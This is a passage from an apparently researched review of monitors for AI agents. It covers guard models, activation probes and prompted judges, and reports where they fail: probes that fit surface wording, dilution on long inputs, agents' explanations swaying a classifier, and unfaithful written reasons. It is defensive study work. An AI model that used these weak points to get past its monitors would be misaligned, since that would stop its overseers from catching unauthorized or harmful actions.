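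The models read the trajectory up to the end, so missing information doesn't explain most of these errors. Across five of the stronger models, average recall was 42.8% when the earliest obligation arose within four actions of the end, and 25.5% when it arose more than 16 actions before the end. Recall fell from 58.3% for trajectories with one obligation to 23.6% for those with five. The trajectories differed in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of distance from the end or the number of obligations.

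Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic trajectories raised the recall of ObligationGuard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, from 15.3% to 57.5%. In a test on 186 SusVibes tasks, the guard reviewed the trajectory when the agent first tried to finish and sent back a list of missing steps. The share of solutions that both worked and passed the security tests rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, compared with 8.1% when the agent only received a reminder to recheck its work. A monitor can therefore address omissions by treating "finish" as an action that needs approval, though most solutions in this test still failed.

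### The cost of more context

All these kinds of harm seem to call for giving the monitor more information. In theory, this can't make the best possible monitor worse. If $z$ is the additional information, then

$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\min\bigl(P(\text{harm}\mid x,z),\ 1-P(\text{harm}\mid x,z)\bigr)\bigr] \le \min\bigl(P(\text{harm}\mid x),\ 1-P(\text{harm}\mid x)\bigr),$$

where the average is over the values of $z$ that occur with the text $x$. The best possible monitor could always ignore $z$. A real Transformer also makes avoidable mistakes, and a longer input can cause more of them, for example by diluting attention or exceeding the lengths seen in training. Extra context helps only if it lowers the unavoidable error by more than it raises the avoidable error.

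Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received more of the transcript. Anthropic suggests that the classifier handles short transcripts better and that the agent's explanations can sway its verdict, but the company doesn't publish figures showing how large the difference was. Anthropic also withholds tool results from the classifier because they can contain text from outsiders that might influence it.

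In Wu and colleagues' tests on YoloFS-Ext, when the judge had no report of a command's effects, showing it the conversation as well as the command reduced harm from 44.1% to 17.6% of dangerous tasks, but raised false positives on the harmless twins from 52.0% to 61.8%. With the report, the judge did best without the conversation. Harm occurred in one of the 102 dangerous tasks and the judge blocked none of the twins, compared with eight harmful outcomes and one blocked twin when it also read the conversation. In YoloFS-Ext, the user never asks for the harmful change. Hiding the conversation wouldn't work as a general design, because a judge that doesn't know the request can't tell whether the user asked for a deletion.

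A selective report can supply the missing facts without making the input much longer. On SABER, the median record of a command's system calls was 62.5 kilobytes, while CAPER's median report was 0.9 kilobytes. But removing the excerpts that showed how a file's contents had changed raised harm on YoloFS-Ext from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came entirely from tasks in which the tool overwrote a file, because without the excerpts the report showed an overwritten file only as a change in size.

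## Do a Transformer's internal activations give a more reliable verdict?

A monitor's input can contain the decisive fact without that fact affecting the verdict. A guard model computes its score from the last layer alone, and earlier layers may hold information that the score doesn't reflect. Designers can use a probe to extract that information.

### How a linear probe works

A probe's score is $\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is an activation vector and training fits only the weights $w$ and the bias $b$. Each layer has one vector per token, so the designer reduces them to a single $h$, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last. Training usually penalizes large weights to keep the probe from fitting the examples too closely.

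Suppose $h$ has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the user did not authorize the action and 0 otherwise. The second is 3 if the command contains the word "force" and 0 otherwise. Every unsafe action in the training data is an unauthorized force-push with $h = (1, 3)$, and every safe one is an authorized command without that word, with $h = (0, 0)$. The table shows the scores for two possible weight vectors, both with $b = -5$.

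| Action | $h$ | Score, $w = (1, 3)$ | Score, $w = (10, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized force-push (training) | (1, 3) | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Authorized ordinary command (training) | (0, 0) | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Unauthorized overwrite without the word "force" | (1, 0) | 0.018 | 0.993 |
| Authorized force-push | (0, 3) | 0.982 | 0.007 |

Both probes fit the training data equally well, but only the one with weights (10, 0) relies on authorization. The penalty favours (1, 3) because those weights are smaller. That probe misses an unauthorized overwrite when the word is absent and blocks an authorized force-push when the word is present, although the activations contain the right answer in both cases.

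### Probes on agent trajectories

Jiao and Anderson looked for information that guard models compute but don't use. They took pairs of trajectories with the same messages and final action. The only difference was that one version left out some information from the description of the tool that the agent called. The scores of three open guard models ranked the unsafe version above the safe one no more often than chance.

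The researchers calculated the difference between the average activations of the unsafe and safe versions at each layer. Ranking the two versions in other pairs along this direction correctly identified the unsafe one in up to 94% of pairs inside the guards and up to 98% inside general-purpose models. Accuracy fell to near chance when the missing information concerned a tool the agent never called, so the direction doesn't respond to just any gap in the text. It may still represent an incomplete description of the called tool rather than an unsafe action, since the two coincide in these pairs.

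The direction for harmful content, such as a dangerous request, was nearly at right angles to the one for unsafe tool use. Each direction also ranked pairs of the other kind less accurately than pairs of its own kind. A probe trained on harmful chat messages may therefore miss a payment that the user never authorized.

Jiao and Anderson then trained probes on six benchmarks of agent trajectories. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes. A monitor that blocks everything can't score above 50. To measure performance on unfamiliar benchmarks, the researchers trained each probe on five and tested it on the sixth. They tested the guards as released.

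| Monitor | Familiar benchmarks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Multi-layer probe on Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Multi-layer probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

On familiar benchmarks, the linear probes beat the best guard by more than 18 points, but most of that lead comes from the training data. Fully fine-tuning the same two networks on the same trajectories gave macro-F1 scores of about 84 and 86, higher than the linear probes and close to the multi-layer ones. Reading the activations reduced training time more than it improved accuracy. The linear probe trained in 0.36 hours, compared with 2.11 hours for full fine-tuning.

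On unfamiliar benchmarks, most of the lead disappeared, and the linear probe on Llama did worse than AgentDoG. The linear probe on Qwen dropped most on TraceSafe, from 77.5 to 41.7. The matched pairs about tool descriptions came from this benchmark, so the activations contain useful information about at least some of its cases, but the probe trained on the other five benchmarks didn't use it. Part of the drop may come from a badly placed threshold, because macro-F1 can be low either when the probe ranks cases poorly or when the threshold is wrong. The comparison also lacks a strong prompted judge, so it can't show whether probes are better than the monitors that commercial coding agents use.

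### Long inputs

Probes can also fail when inputs get longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts surrounded a harmful request with public code and ran to about a million tokens.

Averaging over tokens will almost certainly fail here. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request contributes 3 to the average and each token of ordinary code contributes −1. With $b = 0$, the request alone scores $\sigma(3)$, or 0.95. Adding 900,000 tokens of code lowers the score to $\sigma(-0.9996)$, or 0.27, and the request has almost no effect on it.

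| Monitor | Harmful requests missed, short | Harmful requests missed, long | False positives, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe using only its highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
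| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights must sum to one, so a long prompt dilutes them. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution, but a harmless prompt with a million tokens has many chances to contain one that looks suspicious. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It did nearly as well as a probe that was trained on long prompts and cost 22 times as much to train.

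This is good evidence that pooling matters and that designers can correct a known kind of length failure, but it doesn't show that probes are better than prompted judges. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their main table, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have lower overall error rates (2.0% and 2.2%) than any probe. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The fix for length also doesn't carry over to every other change in the input. The selected probe missed 26.3% of harmful conversations that escalated over several turns, compared with 13.5% for prompted Flash.

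The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data, but another version often did much better on the test data. Small probes with equal validation results can therefore learn different rules, as full Transformers can.

### Wording or meaning?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious prompts learn wording instead of harmfulness. They trained probes to separate one dataset of malicious prompts from one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but recognized between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts in two unfamiliar datasets.

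A lower threshold might not have helped. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model caught none of the malicious prompts in an unfamiliar dataset and flagged about 10% of the harmless instructions in another.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts malicious. After a language model paraphrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. But they flagged 40% to 80% of questions such as how to kill a Python process, which are harmless but contain alarming words.

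The same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful, with at least 96.5% accuracy on every dataset tested. Public benchmarks may have been in the models' training data, but the result suggests that the models could judge harm and that the probes failed to extract that judgment.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports much better generalization. Its probes use activations from one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model to detect conversations in which an error could cause significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes were trained on synthetic data and had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six other datasets, which included medical conversations and tool use.

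The training data probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues took malicious and harmless prompts from different datasets, so a probe could separate them by style alone. McKenzie and colleagues generated both classes with the same process, varied their tone, length and language, and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. The tests also differed, because McKenzie and colleagues discarded ambiguous cases, which makes the task easier. They used GPT-4o to label both the training and test data, so, as they acknowledge, their probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels "high-stakes", though people who checked a sample largely agreed with its labels.

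With carefully constructed data, the probe still relied on some shortcuts. When a user asked whether it was wrong to take a food delivery through the emergency exit, the probe classified the question as high-stakes, but it no longer did so when the word "emergency" was removed. A probe can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the low false positive rates required for a veto. With false positives limited to 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor.

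Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes significantly, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The shortage of labelled unsafe actions that limits threshold tests also limits this remedy.

### Present, used and stable

Claims that a model "knows" an action is harmful combine three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

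- The information is present if a classifier can recover it from the activations of examples it hasn't trained on.
- The model uses the information if changing it inside the network changes the output in the expected way.
- The representation is stable if the same readout works on new tasks, in new formats and after updates to the model.

A probe needs the model's activations to contain the relevant information and the readout to be stable, but it doesn't need the model to use that information. The guards in Jiao and Anderson's study, for example, had information about the called tool that barely affected their scores. Whether the model uses the information matters more for explaining the verdict the model gives in text.

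*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on whether models use the information in their activations. The study covered three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the standard text that follows the instruction grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. When the model wrongly refused a harmless request, the activations were closer to the harmless group at the first position and to the refused group at the second.

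The researchers then changed the activations directly. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the model should answer "No". Moving the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while moving them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Correlation alone couldn't explain this contrast, so the two directions must affect the output differently.

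A probe trained at the wrong position could therefore detect whether a model is about to refuse instead of whether a request is harmful. This matters for a monitor because models make mistakes about what to refuse. But the experiment doesn't show that the model normally relies on the harmfulness direction, since adding a vector can produce activations that rarely occur naturally. It also covers users' requests rather than agents' actions, which can be unauthorized without being harmful in this sense. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) says that earlier mechanistic work correlated internal features with harmful output without identifying the causal mechanisms.

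Studies conflict on whether alarming words mislead classifiers that read a model's activations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a classifier that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. It correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, many of which contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues' probes did far worse on questions from the same source. The two studies used different models, training data and ways of reading the activations, so either result could depend on those choices.

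A probe's stability after model updates is less well tested. A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a network, and an update can change those activations even if the text output hardly changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not systematically tested whether an unchanged probe stays reliable after routine updates. In one narrow test, Zhao, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples that made them comply with harmful requests, and the internal measure of harmfulness barely changed. This result is encouraging, but a new model release involves far more training. An operator would have to retest the probe after every update and probably retrain it.

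### Do written reasons explain the verdict?

Unlike a probe, a prompted judge can give a plain-language reason for blocking an action. A reviewer can use a reason such as "the user asked to delete only merged branches" to see what to check in the trajectory, even if something else determined the verdict.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested whether language models give faithful explanations when they choose the better of two responses. It labelled one response as new and the other as old, or attributed one to a human and the other to a language model, and then swapped the labels. The models consistently favoured the response labelled as new or human, but their written reasons never mentioned the labels.

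*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also measures how often verdicts change after a swap and how often explanations mention the label. The first measure is informative on its own, because a verdict that depends on an irrelevant label is unreliable whether or not the explanation mentions the label. These judges compared pieces of text, so the results are only indirect evidence about vetoes. An operator could run the same test on a monitor by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the branch's creation date.

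*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) builds on such tests to propose, as a practical standard, that a monitor's decision and explanation should stay the same when only an irrelevant cue changes. This would expose some shortcuts, but a monitor that always blocks for the same stated reason would also pass. The test therefore also needs cases where a relevant fact changes, such as the user's authorization, and the verdict should change with it.

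Explanations can still contain information about a model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that reading a model's explanation of its own answer helps an observer predict its answer to a related question. This is compatible with the results on hidden cues, because an explanation can describe a judge's usual behaviour well and still omit the label that changed its verdict in a particular case.

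Guard models that reason before giving a verdict have had less scrutiny. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), their developers generally don't analyse whether the reasoning is faithful, and these guards don't consistently outperform guards that skip it. Na found that a guard's verdict rarely changed when it generated new reasoning, which also suggests that the reasoning may have little influence on the verdict. In *REALGUARD* (2026), the guard decides without writing reasons, and a second component writes an explanation on request. Its developers had people evaluate 386 explanations, and they warn that an explanation that is useful for review isn't necessarily faithful and that fluent explanations can support wrong decisions.

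Designers can also have software calculate the verdict from the model's stated reasons. In *MARS* (2026), a system for analysing malware, a language model lists claims, each with a category and a severity, and ordinary software calculates the score from those fields. A monitor could similarly report whether an action is irreversible and whether the user authorized it, and a fixed rule could use those answers to decide whether to block it. A reviewer would then know which claims caused a block. The claims could still be wrong, and the reviewer would not know why the model made them.

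### Combining probes with text verdicts

Probes are best suited to a first check. If the operator already runs the agent's model, its activations are available without extra computation, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe then needs about a millionth of the computation of a language model monitor. Many operators use agents through a service that doesn't expose activations, so they would have to run a second network to use a probe. Even then, a probe saves time because it generates no text. Jiao and Anderson's probe took 40 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard.

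Probes also return graded scores, which can help an operator decide when to defer a case. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the margins of error overlapped. Probe scores aren't automatically calibrated, however. McKenzie and colleagues' probe was imperfectly calibrated, so they chose uncertain cases by their distance from the median score instead of from 0.5.

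In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, averaging a probe's scores with those of a weaker language model gave better results than either alone, which suggests the two made different errors. Adding the probe to the strongest language model saved computation but didn't raise its best performance. No comparable test on agents' actions shows how often a probe catches unsafe ones that a strong prompted judge misses.

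Access to activations also doesn't yet let anyone certify that a monitor applies the intended rule. To certify a rule such as "block this unless the user authorized it", researchers would have to identify what in the network represents authorization, show that it controls the verdict, and rule out other influences on untested inputs. Probes address the first requirement, and interventions address part of the second. A monitor's written reasons can't supply the missing evidence, because researchers still measure their faithfulness through indirect tests whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this problem as open.
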